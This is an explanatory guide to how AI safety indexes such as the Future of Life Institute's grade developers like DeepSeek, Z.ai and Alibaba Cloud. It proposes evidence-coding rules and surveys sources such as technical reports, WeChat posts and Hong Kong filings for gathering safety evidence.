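# Gathering Safety Evidence on AI Developers That Publish Little in English

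## How safety indexes rate AI developers, and why published evidence decides the grade

An AI safety index is a published rating of the safety practices of AI developers, the companies that train the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The grades cover, for example, whether a company tests new models for dangerous abilities before release, whether it has a written policy on severe risks, and whether its staff can report concerns without fear of retaliation. Nonprofits and university groups produce these ratings for legislators, journalists and others who want to compare companies but will not read every company's technical documents.

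SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks, which are policies on which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do at set thresholds. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open developers are about their models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, is broader than either. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, rates nine companies.

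Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, ranks first with 2.66 on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Five companies score below 1. One is Elon Musk's xAI, with 0.65, and the other four are these:

- Z.ai, with 0.88, is a Beijing company whose former name is Zhipu AI. It makes the GLM models.
- Alibaba Cloud, with 0.87, is the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese group Alibaba and makes the Qwen models.
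- DeepSeek, with 0.47, is a Chinese developer from Zhejiang province that releases models under its own name.
- Mistral, with 0.33, is French, and FLI describes it as the top European AI company.

In Risk Assessment, the part of the index that concerns safety testing, these four companies received an F, and no other company did.

### From evidence to grade

FLI's 2026 safety index assesses every company on 37 questions, called indicators, which are grouped into six domains. Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers the tests a company ran on its current flagship model, including dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Current Harms (nine) covers how models behave on public safety benchmarks, how companies respond to serious incidents, and military use. Safety Frameworks (four) covers companies'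 published policies, and Existential Safety (four) covers whether they have plans to control future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability (four) is mostly about legal structure and whistleblowing, and Information Sharing (ten) is about openness, voluntary pledges and lobbying.

The Future of Life Institute then chooses the companies. For 2026 it used a capability leaderboard from 11 April, checked which developers were still investing in frontier models, and required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

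Reviewers grade each company from an evidence base of documents and facts. Up to 3 June 2026, FLI staff collected system cards (developers' descriptions of a model's abilities, limits and tests), research papers, policies, blog posts, interviews, benchmark scores, news reports and answers to a survey that five of the nine companies returned. They arranged this material in grading sheets, large tables with a column for each company. The entries vary greatly in length. On biological and chemical risk, the entry for DeepSeek's V4 reads only "Not Mentioned", while the entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 lists five groups of tests, including sessions in which nine biology and two chemistry experts probed the model for dangerous help, and explains why Anthropic reached its conclusions.

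Seven outside reviewers read the sheets, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains that match the reviewer's expertise. FLI doesn't set weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer may care most about outside testing and another about bug bounties, which are rewards for finding flaws. FLI converts the letters to numbers, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

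The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), gives the numerical score behind each domain grade. DeepSeek scored 1.00, 1.67, 0.55, 0.00, 1.14 and 1.74 in the six domains, and its overall score of 1.02 is the average of these scores.

This method gives every domain one sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it holds, so the four indicators of Existential Safety together weigh as much as the ten of Information Sharing. It also means that small differences in the final score matter very little. If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a D+ to a D, the company's overall score falls by about 0.007, which is close to the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

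### Why documents carry so much weight

Most of the 37 indicators depend on something the company has chosen to publish. The Safety Frameworks domain covers only published frameworks, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have none. One Risk Assessment indicator measures how clearly a company explains its elicitation (the techniques it uses to draw out a model's full abilities during testing), so a company that elicits well but explains nothing gets no credit on it. The Information Sharing domain grades openness itself. Two of its ten indicators are whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) survey and whether it endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

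The Risk Assessment domain also depends on what companies publish. FLI states that it covers tests the companies have carried out, not promises to test, but the evidence for those tests comes mainly from system cards. How a company presents a result matters too. CyberGym is a benchmark that measures whether a model can find weaknesses in real software. Anthropic reports its CyberGym result as part of a cyber risk evaluation, and FLI lists it under that heading. Z.ai's technical report for GLM-5 also gives a CyberGym score, 43.2%, but FLI notes beside it that the figure has nothing to do with risk assessment, presumably because Z.ai presents it as a measure of the model's skill.

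Current Harms is the domain that depends least on company documents, because four of its nine indicators are benchmarks whose results come from outside organisations. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each earned a C- there, each company's best grade in any domain and well above Meta's D-, though reviewers also marked Meta down for harm to children on its services. This suggests that missing documents account for a good part of the low overall scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Missing documents are a weaker explanation for the scores of DeepSeek, which got a D- in Current Harms, and Mistral, which got an F, because reviewers found that both companies' models did much worse than the others on the safety benchmarks.

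### Grades over three editions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published two editions of its *AI Safety Index* in 2025. The summer edition, published in July, was the first to include DeepSeek. The winter edition, published in December, added Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral joined in 2026. The table gives overall scores with the letter grade in brackets. A dash means FLI did not rate the company.

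| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
| Companies | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Evidence up to | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |

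Anthropic's score hardly changed. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's scores rose sharply in the winter edition and then fell, DeepSeek's almost to where it had started. FLI changed several things between editions, so these figures are not a reliable record of the two companies improving and then relapsing.

The indicators in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) index change between editions. For the winter edition, FLI dropped two tests of how well models withstand attack because it had no procedure it could repeat on new models, and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. One of the dropped tests was an analysis of DeepSeek and other models by the technology company Cisco. That summer, FLI had advised DeepSeek to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). FLI also added three indicators on international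 pledges and moved lobbying from the governance domain to Information Sharing. The 2026 edition added two more indicators to Current Harms, on safety incidents and military use.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also added a summary of Chinese law and standards for each domain to its grading sheets, starting with the winter edition. In the summer 2025 edition, it had conceded that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Zhipu and DeepSeek, because the method rewarded self-governance and information-sharing, which FLI considered far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. The winter reviewers commended several practices that Chinese regulation requires, such as labelling AI-generated content. Some of the winter rise may therefore be due to better-informed reviewers rather than anything the companies did. The summaries cannot explain the fall that followed,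 because FLI kept them in 2026.

The panel also lost two of its eight winter reviewers in 2026 and gained one new one. Risk Assessment grades may depend considerably on who is judging. In both editions, the sheets had "Not Mentioned" against DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud on every indicator of internal testing, yet each company's grade for the domain fell from a D in the winter to an F in 2026. A drop of that size in one domain lowers the overall score by about 0.17. Reviewers may also have judged silence about testing more harshly because the models were newer and more capable, but individual grades are confidential, so nobody outside the process can check.

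The choice of companies also limits comparison over time. Alibaba Cloud has two scores and Mistral has only one, so Mistral has no trend. DeepSeek's scores may end soon. It was outside the leaderboard's top ten when FLI chose the companies for 2026, and FLI kept it for "one additional iteration" because of its research investment.

### Disclosure and practice

Safety indexes set out to grade AI developers' safety practices, including those the companies don't disclose. But reviewers mostly see the information that companies make available to outsiders.

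One indicator in the 2026 sheets covers whether a company lets independent experts test a model before release. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recorded "No public mention". Z.ai, which answered the survey, told FLI that it had commissioned no such testing. Z.ai therefore has a practice gap, meaning that it does not do the testing, and outsiders know this because the company disclosed it. The other three have an evidence gap, because FLI found no evidence either way. Any of them may have hired testers under a confidentiality agreement, or may have hired nobody. All four companies nevertheless received an F in Risk Assessment, which FLI's grading scale defines as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". That definition combines a judgement about the available evidence with a judgement about whether harm is controlled.

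FLI acknowledges that, because companies control what they disclose, it is "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". It also cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful, so a company that publishes a great deal may earn a higher grade than it should for a well-written account of a weak test.

Thin evidence also makes companies hard to tell apart. FLI's 2026 recommendations use the same three paragraphs, word for word, to advise Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a safety framework, go beyond deference to regulators, and set up a whistleblower policy. The advice may well be right for all three, but they are different businesses, and with more evidence FLI would probably have had something specific to say about each.

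An evidence gap can arise even when a company does disclose, if it discloses in places or languages that the rater does not search. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledged in summer 2025 that language barriers might have affected its assessment of non-English material. In the method chapter of the 2026 edition, it promises consistent search protocols for all companies but does not name the languages or platforms its staff searched. Even if applied consistently, a search designed for American system cards will find less about a company that reports to a regulator or posts in Chinese. FLI suggests that Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments partly because regulators expect other things of them. A better search would address this kind of gap and could change the grade.

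In the other situation, the company discloses little anywhere, so searching more languages and registers will turn up little or nothing. The company deserves a low mark for openness, but its safety practices remain unknown. Mistral looks closer to this case. It is a European company that publishes in English, so unread Chinese sources cannot explain its score. FLI also found no mention of testing for Mistral Large 3 in any of the five risk areas on the sheet, from biological weapons to manipulation.

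A rater may find evidence on a company for some indicators but not for others. The Future of Life Institute noted in the December 2025 edition of its safety index that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks and that the company had contributed to setting standards for them. A rater could follow up both points in Chinese sources. In the same edition, the entries on DeepSeek's own tests for dangerous capabilities all read "Not Mentioned".

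## Setting the rules of evidence before the search

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) marked DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba Cloud's Qwen 3.5 Max "Not Mentioned" on biological and chemical risk. FLI staff may have read a long technical report with no passage on the subject, or they may have found no report at all. To know which, a reader needs the rules of the search: which model the staff assessed, when they stopped collecting, where they looked and in which languages, what they accepted as proof, and how they recorded a search that found nothing. A rater should settle these rules before starting, because otherwise the rules tend to fit the companies whose documents turn up first.

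### Company, model family or single release

FLI assesses governance for the whole company but testing for one current flagship model, so each column of the Risk Assessment sheet represents a single release.

This choice changes the result for human uplift trials, which compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without help from an AI model. FLI reports that no company ran such trials on the flagship model it assessed. In the same sheet, FLI records that Anthropic ran two on Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of the Opus 4.7 model it rated, and that an outside laboratory ran a randomised trial that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If FLI had assessed model families, Anthropic and Google would have differed from most of the other companies.

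For dangerous capabilities, it is usually better to assess each release separately, because a test on a weaker model is weak evidence about a stronger one. But this rule disadvantages a company that publishes one safety paper and then several models. FLI relaxed the rule for Google by also using an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro, because the system card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to it. A rater could do the same for every company, counting an earlier document if the company's newer one refers to it. For DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, this would include following references to documents in Chinese.

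Taking the company as the unit has its own risk, because old disclosures stay on file after the company stops making them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the Stanford index, reports that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. An undated company file would still show AI21 Labs as disclosing all three.

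The rater also has to decide which parts of a large corporate group count as the developer, because this determines whose documents to read. FLI credits Alibaba Cloud with a safety strategy that spans the Qwen model team and the Alibaba security team, which suggests that FLI counted work from elsewhere in the group.

### The cut-off date

DeepSeek released V4 after 11 April, when FLI chose its companies, so it had less than eight weeks to publish safety tests of the model before the cut-off on 3 June 2026. If DeepSeek published such tests in July, FLI's entry would still be correct for its date, but a rater working in October would have to write a different one.

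The same cut-off date can give companies very different amounts of time to act and publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used evidence up to 31 December 2024 to score 16 companies on their promises to the US government about safety, security and public trust. By then the first seven signatories had had 17 months, while Apple, which signed in July 2024, had had five. Apple came last with 13%. The short time may explain part of that score, and readers can judge this only because the study gives both the signing dates and the cut-off. Raters assessing a model should likewise record its release date beside the cut-off.

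Some indicators include a deadline. Wan and colleagues ask whether a developer evaluated a model's risks before release and published the results at release. On a strict reading, a report that appears three months later earns no credit. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether users had the information when they started using the model, but the late report is still good evidence that the company tested at all.

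Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove pages from their websites or bury important documents several layers deep. A rater should therefore save a copy of everything cited and record the date of access.

### Channels and languages

FLI's definition of the indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations names only model cards, also called system cards, as a source of evidence. If a company writes no such card but describes its tests in a Chinese-language post or a conference talk, that description could fall outside the definition, even if FLI staff saw it.

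The White House study gives more detail about its search. Wang and colleagues first collected each company's main documents by hand. They then ran a script that queried Perplexity, an AI search service, once for each pair of company and indicator, asking what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator's wording. They checked every link it returned and published the script and the list of sources, so anyone who doubts a score can repeat the search.

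The question was in English, which suited the study because none of the 16 companies is Chinese. For Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, a rater would have to ask it in Chinese as well and write down the Chinese search terms. The rater would also need to record every name a company has used, because a search for "Z.ai" alone will miss documents that the company published as Zhipu AI.

AI tools help find documents but are less useful for showing that none exist. Wan and colleagues found that AI agents improved their search for information, though the team still reviewed every item by hand. When an agent returns nothing, that result does not show which sites it opened. Before a rater records an absence, a person should check a fixed list of source channels, the same for every company, and note any that do not exist for a given company, such as stock-exchange filings for an unlisted one.

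### When a company does not reply

Some ratings ask companies for information directly, and the rater needs a rule for companies that don't respond. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, the first Chinese companies in the index. They asked each company for a transparency report, and seven of the 13 sent one. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the team gathered the information and wrote the report itself, as Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) also shows. The Alibaba and DeepSeek reports cover Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are both older than the models in FLI's 2026 sheets, so a rater cannot simply apply the findings to the newer models.

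Under this rule, a company that sent no report did not automatically score zero. It probably still lost points, because companies that write their own reports can disclose things that no outsider could find. In the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and the mean score rose from 37 to 58. In 2025, with new indicators and fewer companies sending reports, the mean fell to about 40.

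Mistral's missing report may not explain why it lost 37 points between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic did not send a report in 2025 either and lost only 5 points, while Meta sent one and lost 29. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, which they attributed to effort. Another possible explanation is that companies with more to disclose are more willing to reply.

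### What counts as proof

The White House study accepts only information that a company deliberately published, which excludes leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Wang and colleagues argue that this is fairer because companies then control their own scores. FLI also accepts press reports and outside analysis.

Accepting only company documents makes scores easier to check, but raters then cannot record when a company's conduct contradicts its words. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. To keep the baseline consistent, they credited constructive steps whatever else the company did. For companies that publish little, the restriction also excludes most of the available evidence, such as outside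 researchers' tests of their models.

A rater should also decide in advance how specific a statement has to be. For the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams, Wang and colleagues required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection, an American developer, met this test. FLI's reviewers were less strict in 2026, when they gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly higher grades for Safety Frameworks because the companies had dedicated safety teams, which alone would not have met Wang and colleagues' test.

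FLI treated similar cyber evidence from Z.ai and xAI differently. It refused to count GLM-5's 43.2% on CyberGym as risk assessment, but its entry for xAI's Grok 4.1 lists two cyber benchmarks, WMDP Cyber and CyBench, with a comparison to other models, and treats these as the scope of an evaluation. The main difference is that xAI reported its benchmarks under dual-use capabilities, a category of its safety framework, and Z.ai has no framework.

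FLI's judgement is defensible, because the indicator concerns the company's process, and producing a score that nobody uses to make a decision hardly amounts to one. But outsiders can still learn something from the figure about what GLM-5 can do. Two separate indicators would be better, one for whether the company measured the ability and one for whether it used the result to decide anything about release. GLM-5 would then have a result on the first but not the second.

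### What "Not Mentioned" leaves out

FLI also wrote "Not Mentioned" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on manipulation. Readers can work out what that entry means and check it, because FLI links the GPT-5.5 system card and cites pages from it for other risks. FLI links a document for six of the nine models in the sheet, including GLM-5, but none for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. For these three, readers can't tell from the entry which documents the staff read, or whether they read any.

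The wording also varies within the sheet. On uplift trials, FLI wrote "Not Mentioned in the Gemini 3.1 Pro system card" for Google but only "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, with no document named. On bug bounties, it wrote that it had identified no public programme, which reports the result of a search. On biological risk for GLM-5, it wrote that Z.ai had released the same version that went through the final round of safety evaluations, and then that evaluation details are not mentioned. The first statement implies that Z.ai ran evaluations, but FLI gives no source for it.

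The White House study loses the same information because Wang and colleagues give a 0 both when the documents they found were insufficient and when they found none. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have security reasons not to discuss this, so some of the 11 may protect their weights well.

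Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on what they disclose about users' privacy and free expression, separates the two cases. Its researchers enter "No" when a company's disclosure exists but does not cover the point in question, and "No disclosure found" when they find nothing. Both answers score zero, but the next researcher can see from the label whether to look for more documents. Using these labels for DeepSeek V4 would settle the question that FLI's entry leaves open.

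Ranking Digital Rights also has a code for questions that do not apply to a company, and it leaves these out of the average. Without such a code, a company can gain points on questions that do not apply to it. In the White House study, 14 companies received full marks for watermarking sound and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either.

Raters also need a rule for how to treat national law. Ranking Digital Rights makes no allowance for laws that help or hinder disclosure, whereas FLI gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law and lets them decide how much it matters. Either approach can work if raters apply it to every company. Under either one, a law that requires a practice does not prove that a particular company follows it.

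### A second scorer and a reply from the company

Scorers can disagree even when the rules are clear. In the White House study, two scorers separately marked all 480 pairs of company and indicator, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four authors discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But each mark could only be 0 or 1, and the average final score was 53%. Two people giving 1s at random about that often would agree on about half the pairs, so 75.6% is roughly midway between chance and full agreement. These scorers were reading detailed English documents, and a second scorer who reads the language is even more necessary for short or vague documents in Chinese.

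The company being assessed can catch other errors. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Indicators* (2020) describes the peer review, company feedback and quality control behind the scores of 26 companies on 58 indicators. FLI sends companies a survey, but its method chapter describes no step at which they check the draft entries, and the sheets went to reviewers on the day evidence collection closed.

Chinese companies sometimes reply to evaluators. Zhang (2025), in *Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency*, reports that Alibaba and Baidu first gave Ranking Digital Rights feedback on their evaluation for its 2025 index. In that edition, Alibaba's score for governance transparency rose by 21 points, Tencent's by nearly 15 and Baidu's by 11. The comparison with the previous edition is fairly sound because the researchers kept the 2022 indicators and method and compared only questions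 asked in both editions (Ranking Digital Rights, *Score changes since 2022*, 2025).

It is less clear what the rise means for conduct. Zhang attributes it mainly to pressure from international investors, who use such disclosures to judge a company's stability. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2025) described the improvements but said it "remained unclear" how they translate into practice. A rater who records disclosure and practice separately can note the improvement in disclosure without claiming that practice improved.

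### A coding sheet

The six codes below cover the cases in this section. A rater first removes indicators that do not apply to the company, then gives every remaining entry a code. The code records the state of the evidence, and the grade is a separate decision.

| Code | When to use it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Specific result | The company states what it did, or did not do, in enough detail to check | The result, the model, the document and the page |
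| General claim | The company says that it tests for or manages a risk but gives no method or result | The exact words in the original language |
| Third party's report | An outsider describes the company's conduct or tests its model | Who it is, how they know, and any ties to the company |
| Not found | The rater searched named channels and found nothing | The channels, languages, search terms and date |
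| Not searched | The rater has not looked, or could not open a channel | The reason |
| Contradicted | Two sources disagree on the same point | Both sources and their codes |

Z.ai's answer to FLI's survey question on external testing gives a complete row:

| Company and release | Indicator | Code | Evidence | Date | Still to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | External safety testing before release | Specific result | Z.ai told FLI that it had commissioned no such testing (survey question 17) | FLI sent the survey on 20 April 2026 and closed its evidence on 3 June 2026 | Whether anyone tested GLM-5 before release without a commission from Z.ai |

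The rater codes Z.ai's "no" as "Specific result" because it is a clear reply to a clear question. If an outside group later reported that Z.ai had hired it to test GLM-5, the rater would keep the survey answer, add the new report and change the code to "Contradicted".

FLI's entry on DeepSeek V4 and biological risk doesn't justify the code "Not found", because it doesn't list the channels or languages searched. A new rater would have to code the row "Not searched" until they had read DeepSeek's own documents on V4 and checked every channel on the fixed list in English and Chinese.

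## What companies publish themselves: technical reports, Chinese-language posts, stock-exchange filings and talks

DeepSeek had released V4 with a technical report by 23 April 2026, according to *DeepSeek V4* (2026), an article in the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped collecting evidence almost six weeks later. FLI's entry on biological and chemical risk, "Not Mentioned", fits the report, which has no section on safety. But a rater who read only that report would miss what DeepSeek has written about safety in a scientific journal, on a Chinese-language web page and, since September, in papers on how it trains its models.

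Companies write technical reports for other developers, product pages for users, and prospectuses for investors. The audience largely determines what goes into a document, so the absence of safety information means more in some documents than in others.

### Technical reports and model cards

A technical report describes how a company built and trained a model and gives its benchmark scores. A model card is a shorter page that accompanies the model's files, often on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The large Chinese developers usually publish both in English.

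The number of documents differs between companies. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), observes that smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI (the maker of the Kimi models) concentrate on a single flagship model, while Alibaba can support many models of different sizes and types. A rater can read every major DeepSeek report, but for Alibaba must first find out which Qwen document covers the release under assessment.

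Searching a report for words such as "safety" and "risk" is quick but can mislead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses "safe" to describe a way of sharing computer memory, "risk" to describe the choice of model architecture, and "adversarial" in an instruction telling the model to check its reasoning thoroughly. It is better to read the table of contents, the evaluation chapters and the limitations as well. The report's evaluations cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, long documents and tasks the model carries out with tools. The limitations it lists concern the complexity of the architecture and training instability that the company cannot yet explain.

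Some passages that DeepSeek wrote for other purposes bear on safety indicators. To measure how well V4-Pro writes code, DeepSeek collected about 200 tasks from the work of more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30 as a test. V4-Pro passed 67%, compared with 47% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5. FLI treats the ability to do AI research and development as a dangerous capability and criticised xAI for having no data on it. DeepSeek's figure is evidence of something close to that ability. Like Z.ai with GLM-5's CyberGym score, though, DeepSeek presents the figure as a measure of skill and does not connect it to any release decision.

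DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who had used V4-Pro for coding in their daily work. Of these, 52% considered it ready to be their main coding model and another 39% leaned towards yes. FLI's company survey, which DeepSeek did not answer, has three questions on internal deployments, meaning a developer's use of its own models. The staff survey shows that DeepSeek uses V4 internally, but whether anyone monitors that use is unknown.

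The report also describes DSec, the platform on which DeepSeek trains and tests its AI agents. An agent is a model that acts by itself, for example by running commands. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and DSec logs every command run there and its result. DeepSeek says the logs are for resuming interrupted training, tracing where changes came from, and replaying old sessions. It could also use them to look for misbehaviour, but it doesn't mention doing so.

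Developers produce the scores in their technical reports themselves. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested many leading models and got results that differed, to varying degrees, from those the developers had reported. Safety scores call for the same caution, because a technical report is good evidence that the company ran a test, but the result needs outside confirmation.

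### Chinese web pages and rules for users

Chinese developers also publish pages about their models, user agreements and privacy policies for users on their Chinese-language websites, and most of these pages are open to anyone. The links may be at the bottom of the home page or in an app's settings. The Chinese and English versions of a site may differ. Useful search terms include 安全评估 (safety or security assessment), 红队测试 (red-team testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and 用户协议 (user agreement).

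DeepSeek has a Chinese-language page on how its models work and how it trains them. According to Mint, an Indian business newspaper, DeepSeek says it runs safety assessments and red-team tests throughout development and uses safety data in training to improve the models' built-in behaviour. As Mint reports them, these statements name no model, method or result, so a rater should code them "General claim".

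Mint also reports that Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, has an AI safety framework that covers data, algorithms and operations. A rater should read that document before giving credit for it, because a company may call a list of principles a framework. Alibaba's principles for Qwen, which include reliability, safety, privacy protection and human oversight, are closer to such a list.

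A rater can mistake a company's advice to users for evidence of its own conduct. DeepSeek advises people who use its models as agents to restrict the agents' permissions, isolate complex tasks and require human approval for significant operations. This suggests that DeepSeek has thought about what agents can do wrong, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek applies the same rules to the agents its engineers use. Similarly, if a user agreement forbids people to make weapons with a model, the rater still has to ask whether the company detects anyone who breaks that rule.

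Companies can rewrite these pages at any time without announcing it, so the rater's saved copy should be of the Chinese original.

### WeChat official accounts

WeChat is China's main messaging app. Companies publish articles there through "official accounts" (公众号), much as companies elsewhere use blogs, and the posts can contain details that journalists find nowhere else. In August 2025, for example, Fortune (2025) relied on a WeChat post from DeepSeek to report that the company had adapted a new model format to Chinese-made chips.

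WeChat articles open in an ordinary browser, but they are hard to find without a link because general search engines index WeChat poorly. WeChat's own search works better but requires an account. A rater without one can look for company posts in Chinese news stories, which often quote or reprint them. A large group may have separate publishing accounts for the company, its cloud business and its model team, and commentators may use similar names. The rater can identify the right account by checking the registered owner on its profile page.

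A publisher can delete a WeChat article, or WeChat can remove it for breaking the platform's rules. The old link then usually leads to a notice that shows which happened. The notice confirms that an article once existed, but neither kind of removal is evidence about the company's safety practice. Web archives do not always capture WeChat pages properly, so it is safer to save a PDF with the account name, the date and the link.

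A WeChat post shows what the company claimed on a particular day. Many posts are marketing, and a launch post has room for only a few points, so it means little if one doesn't mention safety. If a post mentions safety tests, the rater should look for a longer document about them.

### Listing documents, annual reports and sustainability reports

Listed companies have to publish documents that private ones do not. Z.ai and MiniMax, a developer based in Shanghai, both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. DeepSeek is private, so it has no such filings. ChinaTalk quotes a report by the Chinese news site 36Kr that DeepSeek opened itself to outside investment in mid-April 2026.

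The prospectus, which a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, is usually the longest of these documents. The Hong Kong exchange provides prospectuses and annual reports free of charge on its HKEXnews website, in English and Chinese. Four parts are worth reading for a safety index:

- The business chapter may describe how the company organises its research and tests its products.
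- The chapter on regulation sets out the laws that apply and may state which government filings the company has completed.
- The figures on employees give the number of staff by function.
- The risk factors list the ways in which investors could lose money.

Directors can be liable under Hong Kong law for untrue statements in a prospectus, so a specific statement there, such as the number of people a company employs on model safety, deserves more weight than the same statement in a WeChat post. Risk factors are weaker evidence of what a company does, because lawyers write them partly to protect it from claims by investors. A warning that models may produce harmful content doesn't show that anybody has measured how often they do. Employee figures can also mislead, because safety researchers may be counted under research and development, and staff listed under "security" may guard computer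 networks or moderate content.

The Hong Kong exchange also requires listed companies to report every year on environmental, social and governance matters, in what many companies call a sustainability report. Most of it is unrelated to AI safety, but the exchange's rules ask companies either to describe their whistleblowing procedures in the section on corruption or to explain why they have not. FLI's indicator on the transparency of whistleblowing policies covers reporting channels and protections for staff, so a description of a reporting channel would be evidence on that indicator. The rater would still have to check whether the channel accepts concerns about dangerous models or only about bribery and fraud, and whether an Alibaba Group policy also applies to Alibaba Cloud.

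Zhang attributes the improved transparency of large Chinese companies to pressure from international investors. That suggests listed developers will disclose more of this material than unlisted ones, and raters should allow for the difference when comparing the two. DeepSeek has no obligation to publish a sustainability report, so the lack of one is not a sign of secrecy.

### Talks, interviews and job advertisements

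Company leaders sometimes say things in interviews that they have not put in any document. In an interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, which ChinaTalk translated in November 2024, DeepSeek's chief executive Liang Wenfeng said the company was uninterested in product development and had always aimed for AGI, or artificial general intelligence. FLI uses its indicator on existential safety strategy to assess whether companies developing AGI publish credible plans to prevent catastrophe. The interview is good evidence that the indicator applies to DeepSeek, but not that the company has such a plan.

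Raters should distinguish a named executive's statements from what reporters learn from staff. 36Kr's account of V4's delay, which includes a serious training failure in mid-2025, comes from unnamed insiders, so it is a third party's report even if the insiders work for DeepSeek. The Shanghai news site The Paper compiled a list of DeepSeek researchers who had left for companies such as Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Raters could use lists like this to check whether the people who worked on safety are still at the company.

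Conference programmes list the speakers and their subjects, and the organiser may later publish slides, a recording or a summary in Chinese. Researchers can use these to follow up FLI's remark that DeepSeek's employees have become more outspoken about frontier risks. But an employee may be presenting personal research, so a talk about dangerous-capability evaluations does not prove that the company runs them on its own models.

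Companies advertise jobs on their recruitment pages and on Chinese job sites, usually for a short time. An advertisement for someone to test models for biological risks is evidence that the company wants to do this work, but the company may never fill the post. An advertisement that stays up for a year could mean that the team is growing or that nobody suitable has applied.

### DeepSeek: four sources on its safety tests

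DeepSeek published its most detailed account of its safety tests in September 2025, in a Nature paper on its R1 model. According to tech360.tv, a technology news site, the tests included red-teaming based on a framework from Anthropic, in which testers tried to get the models to produce harmful speech. R1 and the older V3 scored slightly above average on six industry benchmarks. Fang Liang, an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, called these details more "granular" than those DeepSeek had provided before.

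The Nature paper shows that DeepSeek ran particular tests on particular models. But tests for harmful speech don't measure help with biological weapons, and R1 came out 15 months before V4. The paper appeared eight months after R1, too late to earn credit on an indicator that requires results at release. It could arguably count towards FLI's indicator on independent review, which covers experts who verify and critique a company's safety evaluations, because Nature sends papers to outside referees. Referees normally judge a manuscript without repeating the tests, so partial credit seems the most a rater could justify.

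The Chinese page makes a much broader claim, that DeepSeek red-teams its models throughout development, which should apply to V4 as well as R1. Together with the Nature paper, this makes it fairly likely that DeepSeek tested V4 for harmful speech in some way. It gives little reason to believe that DeepSeek tested whether the model would help with weapons or cyberattacks, which the company could easily have left out of its red-teaming.

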